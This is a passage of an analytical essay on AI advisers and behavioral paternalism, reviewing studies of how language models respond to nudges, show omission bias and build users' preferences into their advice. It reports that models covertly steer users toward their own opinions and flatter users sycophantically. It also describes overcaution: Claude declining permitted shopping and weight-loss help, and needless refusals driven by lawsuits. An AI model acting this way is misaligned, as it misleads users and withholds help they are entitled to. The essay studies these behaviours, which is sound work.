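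Rizzo (2014), in *James M. Buchanan*, develops this into a view of choice as self-creation. As part of the evidence, he discusses an experiment in which people put a higher price on a bet with a small chance of a large prize than on a safer bet with a smaller prize, but took the safer bet when asked to choose between them. If they already had a settled ranking, their two answers should have agreed. But people may be bad at pricing bets, so the result doesn't prove that they had no preference.

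The argument also needs a distinction between learning a fact and acquiring a taste. A buyer who discovers on a test drive that the seat hurts her back could have got that fact from a better AI system. But if an afternoon in a quiet car makes her care about quiet for the first time, her earlier records would not have shown that preference. People probably acquire new tastes more often when choosing a first car or a new career than when buying a tenth box of printer paper.

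Researchers could give similar buyers the same facts and the same test drives in different orders. If the order made no difference to what they wanted, that would favor Sunstein by suggesting that their tastes already existed. If the order changed what they wanted, and both groups were still content a year later, Buchanan's view would look better. His claim about free will is harder to test. An engine that predicted most purchases correctly wouldn't refute that claim, but would make it matter less to car buyers.

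### Whether data reveals the taste

Even if the woman has settled tastes, her purchases may not reveal them. Let *v* be the extra amount she would pay for the gasoline car's other qualities, such as acceleration, *S* the fuel savings from the hybrid, *P* its extra price, and *β* the share of the savings she counts. She buys the gasoline car if *v* > *βS* − *P*, but she should buy it only if *v* > *S* − *P*. With the figures above, the first threshold is −$200 and the second is $4,000. If she buys the gasoline car, an engine with the correct value of *β* can establish only that *v* is above −$200. Her *v* could be $0, which would make the purchase a mistake, or $5,000, which would make it correct.

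The engine could estimate both her bias and her tastes from many car purchases at different gas prices, provided neither changed, but people buy too few cars for that. It would have to rely on her other purchases or on other people's cars, and someone who is impatient about dessert may be patient about cars. Rizzo and Whitman's objection that Sunstein generalizes too readily from some people to others has less force against an engine that advises one person, but it still applies when the engine relies on other people's purchases.

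Unlike a label, it can also ask her whether the acceleration is worth $4,000 over ten years. Her answer might depend on the wording, but it would probably be better evidence than her last purchase.

So far, personalization seems to capture less of a person than its name suggests. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) reports experiments in which most personalized AI agents showed little sign of preserving individual differences in how distinctive or varied people's choices were. That doesn't establish whether people would have been happy with the agents' choices. A more direct test would give each car buyer two unlabeled recommendations, one based on her own data and one on the data of someone of similar age and income. If buyers usually preferred their own, and still did after living with the car, their data would reveal something personal. If they had no preference, the recommendation engine would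 be little better than a good guide for people of that age and income.

### When people nearly always follow the advice

Sunstein answers the worry that people will stop deciding for themselves with his earlier point that some people would rather not choose. Someone who hates shopping for cars and lets an AI system decide has used what he calls second-order agency, the choice of whether to choose.

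McCord replies that the more people delegate, the more reason they have to keep delegating. Suppose an engine chooses well 80 percent of the time and the woman, on her own, 70 percent, so she gains by following it. After ten years without practice, she chooses well on her own only 60 percent of the time, so she has even more reason to follow it. She is worse off than before only if the engine disappears or its owner changes it to serve someone else, but by then she may not notice the change. The Cosmos Institute essay also predicts that people who already deliberate well will use engines as tools, while others will hand over their judgment.

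How often people follow an AI system's advice doesn't show whether they are still choosing for themselves. Suppose 5 of every 100 recommendations are bad, and two users each reject 5. One rejects exactly the bad ones, while the other rejects five at random and so follows nearly all the bad ones. The first user is still making her own choices, but being able to opt out hardly protects the second.

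A researcher could test Sunstein's view against McCord's by adding a few bad recommendations to an engine's suggestions, provided that users consented in advance and could undo any purchase. If people who had used the engine for years still caught the bad recommendations, Sunstein could fairly say that the choices remained their own. McCord's view would gain support if they caught fewer each year, and fewer than a randomly chosen group that didn't have the engine.

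The comparison could include the AI proposed in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), which would ask questions and support people's own inquiry instead of arranging their options. It might ask the woman what she disliked about her last car and let her rank the cars herself. If its users ended up with equally good cars and caught more bad advice, there would be little reason to prefer a system that ranks the cars. If they gave up halfway and bought whatever the dealer suggested, Sunstein's engine would look better.

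No such test would settle the whole disagreement. McCord values self-rule for its own sake, so he would object to a lifetime of recommendations even from an engine that never failed. Sunstein could answer that a person who knowingly prefers to live that way is ruling herself.

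## Evidence on the biases of AI advisers and their knowledge of users

A choice engine can help the car buyer only if the AI system behind it makes fewer mistakes than she does. Most such engines would probably run on a large language model, an AI system trained on text to answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Researchers have begun to test these models much as others tested politicians and aid officials. The results give the most support to the critics' objection about bias, because many models follow defaults or sales labels even more readily than people do. They give the least support to the prediction that the advice will lead people into worse decisions. Evidence on whether models can identify what a particular person wants is more limited and mixed.

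### Defaults and sales labels

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, compared eight models with people in a game. The player picks one of several baskets containing hidden numbers of prizes, and loses a few points for each number uncovered. In some rounds, the game offered one basket as the default. People took that basket 88 percent of the time when it was the default and 51 percent when it wasn't. GPT-4o, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku always took the default, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro took it about as often as people.

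Taking the default was a good choice in this game because it was the basket with the most prizes. It raised people's average earnings from 161 points to 175, and the models that always took it earned about 180. The results for suggestions are more worrying. Some rounds began with a message recommending a randomly chosen basket, which people followed 37 percent of the time and the models between 62 and 99 percent. Without a suggestion, GPT-4o and people both earned 171 points. With one, people earned 172, but no model averaged more than 159.

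Those models are now old. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models, most of them newer, as shopping agents, systems that can act, for example by clicking through web pages. Each agent chose between two similar products. Sometimes one product had a line under its name labeling it, for example, a best seller or the top pick of the review site Wirecutter. Thirty people chose between the same pairs. On average, such a line made people 9.9 percentage points more likely to choose the product, and made Claude Sonnet 4 37.2 points more likely to choose it.

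Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured, but their figures are less clear. Only 8 of the 17 models responded to the added lines more strongly than people did. GPT-5 was slightly above the human figure and o3 slightly below it. When the two products had the same rating and price, a label shifted GPT-5's choices by 53 points. The researchers didn't test people under those conditions, and people might also rely on a label when nothing else distinguishes the products.

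Some of the agents' other habits aren't obviously biases. o4 Mini was 81 points more likely to choose a product if it had the higher customer rating, compared with 5 points for people. Ratings are a poor measure of quality, but buying the better-rated of two toasters can be reasonable for a shopper who knows nothing else about them. That doesn't justify the choices of GPT-4.1 Nano, which nearly always picked the product it had looked at first.

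The most recent of these experiments, *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each of the three companies. The agents bought groceries for a dinner, choosing between two products in each of six categories. They kept a preselected product about 92 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the shop's design had no influence. This fell to 86 percent with reasoning switched on, a setting in which the model works through intermediate steps before it acts. The drop was largest for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which went from 84 percent to 48 percent, about the rate expected if the default had no effect.

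Advocates of paternalism have hoped that slow, deliberate thinking would protect officials from bias. In these models, reasoning protected against defaults but not against a label saying that a product had the highest customer satisfaction. Agents chose the labeled product 96 percent of the time without reasoning and 98 percent with it.

This experiment is better evidence that a shop's design influences agents than that the design harms anyone. The imaginary user asked the agent only to select the products it preferred, so no choice could be wrong for her. The comparison with people also relies on an earlier study. In a harder test, the user would tell the agent that one guest can't drink milk, and the shop would preselect ordinary milk.

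Even so, the findings bear on Glaeser's argument that a firm can mislead one official more cheaply than many consumers. A popular model resembles the official. People who ask the same model about a product don't get independent opinions, so a label that changes the model's recommendation may affect all of them.

### Doing nothing

A model can also be biased about the decision itself. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting, as when a parent refuses a vaccine that is much safer than the disease. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025 that language models had a stronger omission bias than people and usually favored doing nothing in moral dilemmas. Most of the models also leaned toward answering "no", so reversing the wording of a question could reverse their advice.

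A model that answers "no" to "Should I report my colleague?" may favor inaction or may just favor the word "no." Asking "Should I keep quiet?" separates the two tendencies, because a model that favors inaction will now say yes. *OMIT the Action* (2026) is about measuring omission bias independently of wording. The 2025 results came from models such as GPT-4o, so they don't show whether current models still favor inaction.

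### Opinions in the advice

An adviser that ignores every sales label may still steer people toward what it favors, as the patient students in Cologne did. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, looked for this in six models, using 220 questions that have no correct answer. The questions covered public policy (such as whether governments should cancel student debt), moral dilemmas, etiquette, choices between software tools, and how far to trust AI.

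The researchers first made each model pick a side. Then, in a new conversation, a user said that someone had asked them the question, that they were leaning toward one answer, and that they wanted help thinking it through. A second user said the same but leaned the other way. Two other AI models scored the replies from −4 to +4, where a positive score meant that the reply supported the side the model had picked. If *a* is the score when the user leans toward that side and *b* the score when the user leans against it, then:

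own influence = (*a* + *b*)/2

user's influence = (*a* − *b*)/2

A model that fully agrees with whoever is asking scores +4 with one kind of user and −4 with the other, so the model's own influence is 0 and the user's is 4. Grok 4.6 told both kinds of user that governments should not cancel student debt. Both replies scored +4, so Grok's own influence is 4 and the user's is 0.

The first three columns of figures in this table cover the policy questions. The last column covers all topics and gives the share of one-sided replies in which the model didn't state a view as its own.

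| Model | Own influence | User's influence | No verdict | One-sided without stating a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% | 89% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% | 99% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% | 94% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% | 90% |

On policy questions, three of the models mostly agreed with the user, two mostly avoided a verdict, and only Grok argued strongly for its own side. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse have similar results in the table but probably avoided a verdict for different reasons. When the researchers made them choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 percent of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4 percent.

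Every model pushed its own side at least four times as hard on the moral questions. Some of those questions may have been less open than the researchers intended. One was about what an executive should do if they can secretly read a competitor's confidential plans. Whichever way the user leaned, Claude Sonnet 5 argued against using the plans, as most human advisers probably would.

Pradhan and colleagues counted a reply as covert steering if it criticized or praised only one side but did not state a view as the model's own. They had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol judge each reply on these two criteria in separate steps. When judging whether a reply stated a view, the models saw the question and the reply but not which way the user was leaning.

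The model one-sidedly criticized the user's position in 46 percent of replies when users leaned against the side it had picked, and in 16 percent when they leaned toward it. In 85 percent of the critical replies, the model never mentioned having a view. When the decision was the user's own, such as choosing a policy for their own team, the user's leaning had less effect, and the share of all replies that stated a view rose from 8 to 15 percent.

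Replies counted as "covert" differ in how easily a user could detect their slant. Grok's flat "No" on student debt counts as covert because Grok didn't present it as an opinion, but any user could tell which side it took. The slant would be harder to detect in a reply from Claude Sonnet 5 about whether a small team should keep its code in one repository or several. The reply offered to "pressure-test" whichever view the user held, then mostly favored a single repository.

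An honest adviser that is forced to choose will pick the side with better arguments and criticize the other, so a one-sided reply isn't necessarily a sign of prejudice. Pradhan and colleagues looked for the cause in Ministral, Muse and Qwen, models whose inner workings anyone can download and examine. They found a pattern of internal activity that differed according to whether the user agreed with the side the model had picked. When they reversed this pattern, Qwen's average score fell from +1.29 to −1.76, meaning that it argued against the side it had picked. A random disturbance of the same strength had little effect. Ministral also reversed, though about half of its replies became garbled unless the researchers used a weaker intervention, and Muse barely changed.

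This is good evidence that an internal verdict shapes the advice, at least in two models. It doesn't show where the verdict came from, and a model could have reached it by weighing the arguments. But the verdict didn't have to shape the advice, since all six models wrote a case for either side at nearly full strength when a user asked for the best one.

A model's advice in a longer conversation can also depart from its own ideal. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked GPT-5.5 how to divide a £97 lottery prize between the winner and a malaria charity. It gave the charity everything all 20 times. But when real people discussed the decision with it, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. The researchers think it accommodated the views of the people it advised.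 If so, what a model picks on its own is a poor predictor of its advice, and the single replies that Pradhan and colleagues studied may overstate how strongly a model would promote its own ideal in a real discussion.

None of these experiments let the model take an option away from anyone. Researchers could test a model for projective paternalism by giving it the three payment plans from Cologne and letting it decide which ones a chooser may have. They could also settle whether its own tastes cause the restrictions it imposes, a question the original experiment left open for people because researchers cannot make a student temporarily more patient. They can instruct a model to choose more patiently for itself, and if its restrictions on other people then became stricter too, its own tastes would be the cause.

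### Predicting what a person will choose

Even a model that defers to a user's own tastes has to find out what they are. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) tested whether models could predict the decisions of 1,648 people in six problems, such as whether to drive or take public transit on a ten-mile trip. GPT-4.1 predicted the decisions first from the problem alone, then with personal details such as age and country added, and finally with a transcript of the person's chat up to that point as well.

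With all this information, it was right between 48 and 76 percent of the time, depending on the problem. The largest gain was on an investment decision, where its accuracy rose from 28 percent to 62 percent with the personal details, and to 76 percent when the chat was added. The chat added nothing in four of the six problems, which isn't surprising because it was about unrelated matters, such as whether the person liked pop music.

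The transit problem shows why the baseline matters. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 34 percent with the problem alone to 63 percent with all the information provided. But there were only two options, so reversing its first set of guesses would have been right about 66 percent of the time. The obvious baseline is to predict the more popular option for everybody. If 70 percent of people would drive, that rule is right 70 percent of the time without using any knowledge of individuals. Pilli and Nallur compare the model with itself when it had less information, so their figures don't establish that it would do better than this rule.

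Newer models weren't better at this. With the simplest instructions, GPT-4.1 correctly reproduced the presence or absence of a bias in people's choices in 9 of 12 comparisons, and GPT-5 in only 4. Other researchers have found that language models overestimate how rational people are, whereas paternalists usually justify intervention by pointing to people's irrationality.

Language models seem to predict people's answers much better when they have more information about them. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues reported interviewing 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and giving the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted their answers to a social survey 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, about 14 points better than it did from demographic facts. Few car buyers would agree to a two-hour interview, but an assistant that has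 talked to someone every day for a year may know as much about them.

A paternalist needs to know what people want, and even a perfect forecast of their behavior may not show that. A model might correctly predict that a worker will leave his pension form in a drawer without any information on whether he wants the pension. He could tell it, but models sometimes take such answers too literally. In the shopping experiments by Cherep and colleagues, agents told that the user was on a tight budget chose almost entirely by price, a change the researchers compare to flipping a switch. A real shopper on a tight budget might still pay 50 cents more for a kettle with far better reviews.

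In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that tries to infer the wishes behind users' behavior. In one example, a student has ChatGPT do her homework although she wants to learn the subject. The system might infer that she has taken on too many commitments and block out study time in her calendar. This is pure behavioral paternalism, since the system evaluates her behavior by the goals it attributes to her.

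The system observed 12 people's computer use for at least four days. They rated its proposed actions as better at meeting their underlying needs than those of a comparison system. In a separate evaluation, users rated its insights as deeper than those of an existing method (1.17 against −0.37 on a scale from −3 to 3) but slightly less accurate (1.30 against 1.72).

Ratings like these are weak evidence of accuracy, because people readily recognize themselves in general descriptions. Most students would think "You take on more than you can finish" describes them. The researchers could measure this effect by mixing in a few insights drawn from a stranger's data.

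### What people decide afterward

Many researchers worry about sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A sycophantic choice engine would be the opposite of a paternalist, since it would praise the mistakes it was supposed to correct. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* tests whether such advice makes people's choices more extreme. Each of 1,510 American adults faced 10 of 30 kinds of decision, such as how much to save, how much to give a stranger, and whether to lease a hybrid car. They first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions they then chose immediately, and for others they chatted for a few minutes with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o before choosing.

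The models gave 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions made choices that were closer together than they would have been without the chat. Suppose that, without a chat, people who lean toward generosity would give a stranger $2 on average and people who lean the other way would give $1. A chat with the average effect would bring the first group down to about $1.89 and the second up to about $1.10, closing about a fifth of the gap.

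Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82 percent had expected the gap to widen. It narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though many of these changes could have been due to chance. The gap widened notably in only one task, pricing two bags of coffee, and chance could easily produce one such result among 30.

The researchers suspect that people learn from the advice but discount the flattery. A user who expects six arguments in ten to favor her doesn't become more confident when she hears six, but she can still use the facts that come with them. Several results fit this explanation. Choices converged more when the model stated more facts and among people who used AI at least weekly. A version instructed to be more supportive gave about 77 supporting arguments in every 100, and this extra flattery canceled nearly all the convergence without driving people's choices apart.

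Those results probably apply to more than the two models in the experiment. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but about three quarters were less one-sided than the original two. The tendency hasn't grown since 2024.

People's choices can converge without improving, since a generous person and a thrifty one should probably give different amounts. In the tasks that had a correct answer, talking to the AI raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average person who had the chat did better than about 55 percent of those who didn't. In the other tasks, people became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, but nobody could check whether they had.

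The gap could also have narrowed because of the drift that McCord fears. If the model's own choice were to give $1.50, a pull toward that choice would lower what generous people give and raise what thrifty people give, just as correcting two opposite mistakes would. Researchers could separate the two explanations by recording the model's own choice first, as Pradhan and colleagues did. In tasks where that choice was more extreme than either group's, a pull toward it would move both groups in the same direction.

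In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, advice had no clear effect. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to GPT-5.5, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could be due to chance. But with about 150 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out an effect. The true effect of talking to the AI could be anything from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1.

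GPT-5.5 endorsed what the person was planning in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. People still rated it as more trustworthy and its advice as better. Those who found their adviser more agreeable also found it less manipulative, whether the adviser was a person or an AI. Being free to ignore advice therefore protects users less, because a user who feels well advised has little reason to look elsewhere.

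None of these experiments asked people much later whether they were glad of their decisions, which is the standard behavioral paternalists set for themselves. A 2025 study by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, which Maier and colleagues cite, comes closer. It found that people readily follow personal advice from AI but their well-being doesn't improve. A fair test of a choice engine would give a random half of car buyers access to it, then ask all the buyers a year later whether they would buy the same car again.

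## The incentives of AI developers and their rules against paternalism

An AI adviser's habits come largely from the company that trains it. OpenAI's staff decide, for example, whether ChatGPT answers a question about fasting, adds a warning or suggests a doctor. That makes OpenAI a choice architect for the 1.2 billion weekly users it said it had in September 2026. Not all its restrictions are paternalistic. Refusing to help build a bomb protects other people, and some refusals protect the company. OpenAI (2025) lists protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm" as one of three goals in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave.

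### Pressures to please users

Developers commonly train a model by asking people which of two replies is better, then rewarding the model for replies like the preferred ones. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this training, usage-based pricing and targets for keeping customers all favor whatever sounds good at the end of a reply.

The strength of the second pressure depends on how the company earns money. Suppose each conversation costs a developer one cent. A subscriber who pays $20 a month leaves it $17 if she has 300 conversations and $10 if she has 1,000, so it wants her to renew but not to talk more. A free user who brings in two cents of advertising per conversation leaves it $3 at 300 conversations and $10 at 1,000. Advertising therefore gives the company a reason to encourage heavier use, which a flat fee doesn't.

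OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid versions in February 2026. It promised that ads wouldn't influence answers and said it didn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. Anthropic announced the same month that its assistant, Claude, would carry no ads, though the company still gains when subscribers renew.

Companies set usage targets. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that the head of ChatGPT had told staff in October that a safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that the company aimed to raise daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

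Users also put direct pressure on developers. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a warm and often flattering model, with GPT-5, but so many people protested that it soon restored the old model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe many smaller adjustments of tone. An update that February made replies "more measured and grounded". Another in early March cut unnecessary caveats, and one two weeks later cut teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which sound like an attempt to keep people chatting.

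### Pressures to restrict them

But lawsuits give developers an incentive to be more restrictive. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility, but it introduced parental controls the next month. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, and that this had made it less useful to many people who had no mental health problems.

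The law gives a developer little reason to worry about those people. If a needless refusal wastes ten minutes for each of a million users, they lose about 19 years in total, but none of them has a case worth taking to court. Press coverage adds to the imbalance because needless refusals rarely make the news. By contrast, Anderson and colleagues cite news reports of people whose delusions grew over weeks of chatting, some of whom ended up in a hospital or jail.

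Governments have mostly focused on children. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protect young users of their chatbots, and in October California passed a law requiring companion chatbots to remind minors to take breaks. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced separate rules for users aged 13 to 17. *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* (Curry, 2025) links this change to outside pressure.

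Few critics of paternalism object to protecting children, and Mill exempted children from his argument for liberty. But a company has to identify teenagers to protect them, and in January 2026 OpenAI began estimating people's ages from how they use ChatGPT. Suppose 10 of every 100 users are teenagers and the software classifies 90% of teenagers and 90% of adults correctly. It restricts 9 teenagers and 9 adults, so half the people it restricts are adults. Those adults can get the ordinary version back if they are willing to prove their age with a photograph or an identity document.

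Adult content shows the same conflict. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported on the idea in early 2025. In October Altman promised to allow erotica for verified adults by December, on the principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". In December OpenAI postponed the feature.

The two sets of pressures may not cancel out, because they apply to different mistakes. A developer has the most reason to restrict a model where harm would be dramatic and easy to trace to a conversation, and to let it flatter people where harm would be slow and hard to trace. The same assistant could therefore be too cautious about a user's medication and too enthusiastic about her business plan.

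### What the published rules promise

OpenAI ranks the rules for its models by who can override them. Nobody outside the company can override the highest ones, while users can change the lowest, called guidelines, just by the way they talk. The company says it puts as many rules as possible in this lowest group to "avoid being paternalistic". Under these rules, the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without lecturing the user on ethics. It may push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but it should respect the user's final decision.

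The Model Spec also forbids models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI. In one example, a user with little money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the model should say that the free plan may serve them well. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes this as a commitment to optimize for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That leaves OpenAI to judge which time spent with its product is beneficial.

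The ban on seeking revenue doesn't cover businesses that build their own services on OpenAI's models. These businesses' instructions outrank the user's, and one example in the Model Spec permits a shop's assistant to steer customers who ask about rivals back to the shop's own products. Customers would expect that in a shop, but they might not expect it from an app presented as a financial coach.

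Some of the rules restrict users for the sake of their independence. Under one of the highest-ranking sections, the model should help people find their own way and not make decisions for them. If a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, the model should tell her that only she can decide. This protects the judgment that McCord worries about losing. But Sunstein would call it paternalistic toward a user who has thought about the breakup for months and wants a verdict, and she can't switch the rule off. OpenAI also tells models to "default to inaction" when two of the highest rules conflict, which is questionable if language models are already biased toward inaction.

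Anthropic relies more on general judgment. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, it asks the model to give weight to people's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic or imposing its own idea of what is good for them. Claude should be engaging only in the way that "a trusted friend who cares about our wellbeing" is. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, so Claude can write code for someone who doesn't want a programming lesson. This standard is close to the behavioral paternalist's, and Claude has the same difficulty working out what a stranger would endorse.

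Anthropic asks its model to judge what is good for people case by case. OpenAI says it avoids training models to obey only the instructions that fit the company's view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But writing rules also takes moral judgment, as the rule about breakups shows. The advantage of OpenAI's approach is that outsiders can more easily find the rule they disagree with.

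### What the models did

OpenAI's February 2025 rules for its models prohibited sycophancy. In late April the company released an update to GPT-4o that praised users' bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. It later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes together had weakened the main signal limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users who tried it seemed to like it.

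That was a failure to follow a published rule. A later experiment shows that different companies' models also behave differently when the rules leave room for judgment. In *Adaptive Capitulation*, Lee (2026) gave three models the same short conversations, in which a distressed 30-year-old says people look down on them and then asks for help with something that might win respect. The table gives the share of replies that helped with the request.

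| What the user wanted | Claude 4.6 | GPT 5.4 | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A luxury item that would impress people | 0% | 74% | 98% |
| A way to meet someone famous | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| Weight loss, perhaps through drugs and surgery | 0% | 100% | 100% |

All three models usually told the user that the bag, the partner or the new body wouldn't solve the problem. GPT and Grok then mostly helped anyway, but Claude didn't. When asked about the luxury item, Claude gave no shopping advice and asked an average of four questions about how the user was feeling.

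Claude was right by the standard of behavioral paternalism if the user would later have been glad not to buy the bag, but the user is invented, so nobody can know. Claude's reply is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's constitution, under which Claude should avoid being condescending about people's ability to make informed decisions. GPT usually gave an opinion and then the information, which is closer to what soft paternalists recommend, though Lee fears that a distressed user will take from such a reply only what she wanted to hear.

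Lee ran 900 sessions, but they repeated three scripts on three models, with settings that reduced random variation. The results are good evidence about those nine pairings of script and model, but they only weakly support conclusions about how paternalistic each company's model is in general.

### How users rate conversations that displace their judgment

The best evidence about ordinary use comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used software to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude over about a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The software checked for the risk that Claude would give users false beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over their personal decisions and actions. For example, a user might ask Claude to declare a partner "toxic", or might send an ex a message exactly as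 Claude wrote it.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of the most common kind daily. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases, the share was about 8 percent for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1 percent for those about software development.

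These figures measure risk rather than actual harm. Signs that a user had actually come to believe something false appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations. Signs that a user had acted against their own values, such as regret over a message Claude had drafted, appeared in 0.018 percent. The true numbers are probably higher, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell Claude. The classifications are also rough. They were within one level of a human rater's more than 95 percent of the time, but there are only four levels, so a mild case can easily be classified as moderate.

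The researchers checked how users felt about such conversations in a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only when there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted or judged against their own values.

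A developer that trains on such ratings could make its model worse by users' own standards. Suppose 100 people ask for help with a breakup message. If the model writes the whole message, 80 approve. Later, 20 of those 80 regret sending it, but only 2 change their rating, so the developer counts 78 approvals. If the model first asks what they want to say, 70 approve and none regret it. Writing the whole message therefore gets more approvals, 78 to 70, but it would get only 60 if everyone who regretted sending the message changed their rating.

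The ratings don't prove that this happens. People rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. The pattern held across all subjects, so it isn't only because people are more grateful for help with relationships than with spreadsheets. But people who ask for a verdict may be easier to please.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, software that imitates human judgments and rewards a model during training. They wrote 360 prompts meant to tempt Claude into taking over, had it answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to pick the best answers. This selection barely changed the share of answers in which Claude took over. Anthropic's training signal was therefore safer than raw thumbs-up ratings seem to be, but it did little to correct the problem.

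Some of the answers that test counted as "disempowering" may have been good ones. When a user asked for a moral judgment, the test counted a direct answer against the model and a refusal or a question about the user's own values in its favor. But a user may be exercising her judgment when she asks for a second opinion. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer.

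### Glaeser's argument applied to a developer

Glaeser expected officials to err more than citizens because they have less reason to learn the truth and are cheaper to mislead. A large AI developer has a stronger reason to learn the truth than most officials. It can spread the cost of one investigation over all its users, and its income grows with the number of users, whereas a regulator's salary does not. It can also run studies that are too large for anyone else. Researchers need about 33,000 people in each group to detect reliably whether a change in advice raises the share of people content with their decisions from 70 to 71 percent. A university would struggle to recruit that many, but a developer with a billion users could do it in a day.

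What the developer chooses to learn depends on the weight it gives to users' welfare (Glaeser's *β*), which varies with the mistake. Suppose a model gives 1,000 subscribers faulty code and 900 notice. If one in ten of those cancels a $20 monthly subscription, the company loses $1,800 a month. If the model wrongly tells 1,000 others that their business plans are brilliant, perhaps only 50 ever blame the model, and at the same cancellation rate the company loses $100 a month. If the praise also keeps 10 people from cancelling, the company gains $100 a month overall. For that mistake *β* is negative, and more research would only help the company flatter people more effectively.

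A developer can be both the official in Glaeser's argument and the firm that profits from the official's mistakes. It can end up with a flattering model without deceiving anyone if it keeps rewarding what users like.

A developer's mistakes also reach all its users at once. An error that affects 500 million people for four days adds up to about 5.5 million person-years, about as much as a bad law that binds 1.8 million people for three years. But a developer can reverse its mistakes much faster than a legislature can. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days because users noticed and posted absurd examples. Less obvious problems last longer. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk to users' judgment rose through much of 2025. The researchers can't say whether Claude or the people rating it changed.

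Outsiders may also find it easier to influence one company than to persuade its users. A July 2025 executive order told American agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of ideological neutrality. For a developer that wants those contracts, changing its model for everyone may be easier than maintaining two versions. Pressure on one company can also help users, as in the Raine family's lawsuit. Persuading millions of parents to watch their children's chats would have taken years, but the company added parental controls within weeks.

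### Safeguards

Anderson and colleagues propose that every developer offer at least one opt-in mode that it trains and judges by users' long-term well-being. Users could pick a role for the assistant: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would have to explain its objections briefly, and the user could overrule it. The developer would measure results over weeks or longer, such as users' regret and progress toward their goals.

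This answers several of the critics' objections. People state their own goals, so the developer has less to guess, and only those who want a coach get one. But they would be volunteers, like the workers who joined Save More Tomorrow, and people who enjoy flattery may not sign up. The developer would also choose how to measure success. If it counted progress toward goals, it could improve its score by encouraging people to set easy ones. A randomized trial like the one suggested for choice engines would be a fairer test, especially if an outside group ran it.

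ChatGPT's existing settings let users choose a base style and adjust its warmth and use of emoji, but a colder tone doesn't guarantee more honest advice. Settings also help only people who know they need them, and a man who believes his business plan is brilliant has no reason to change them.

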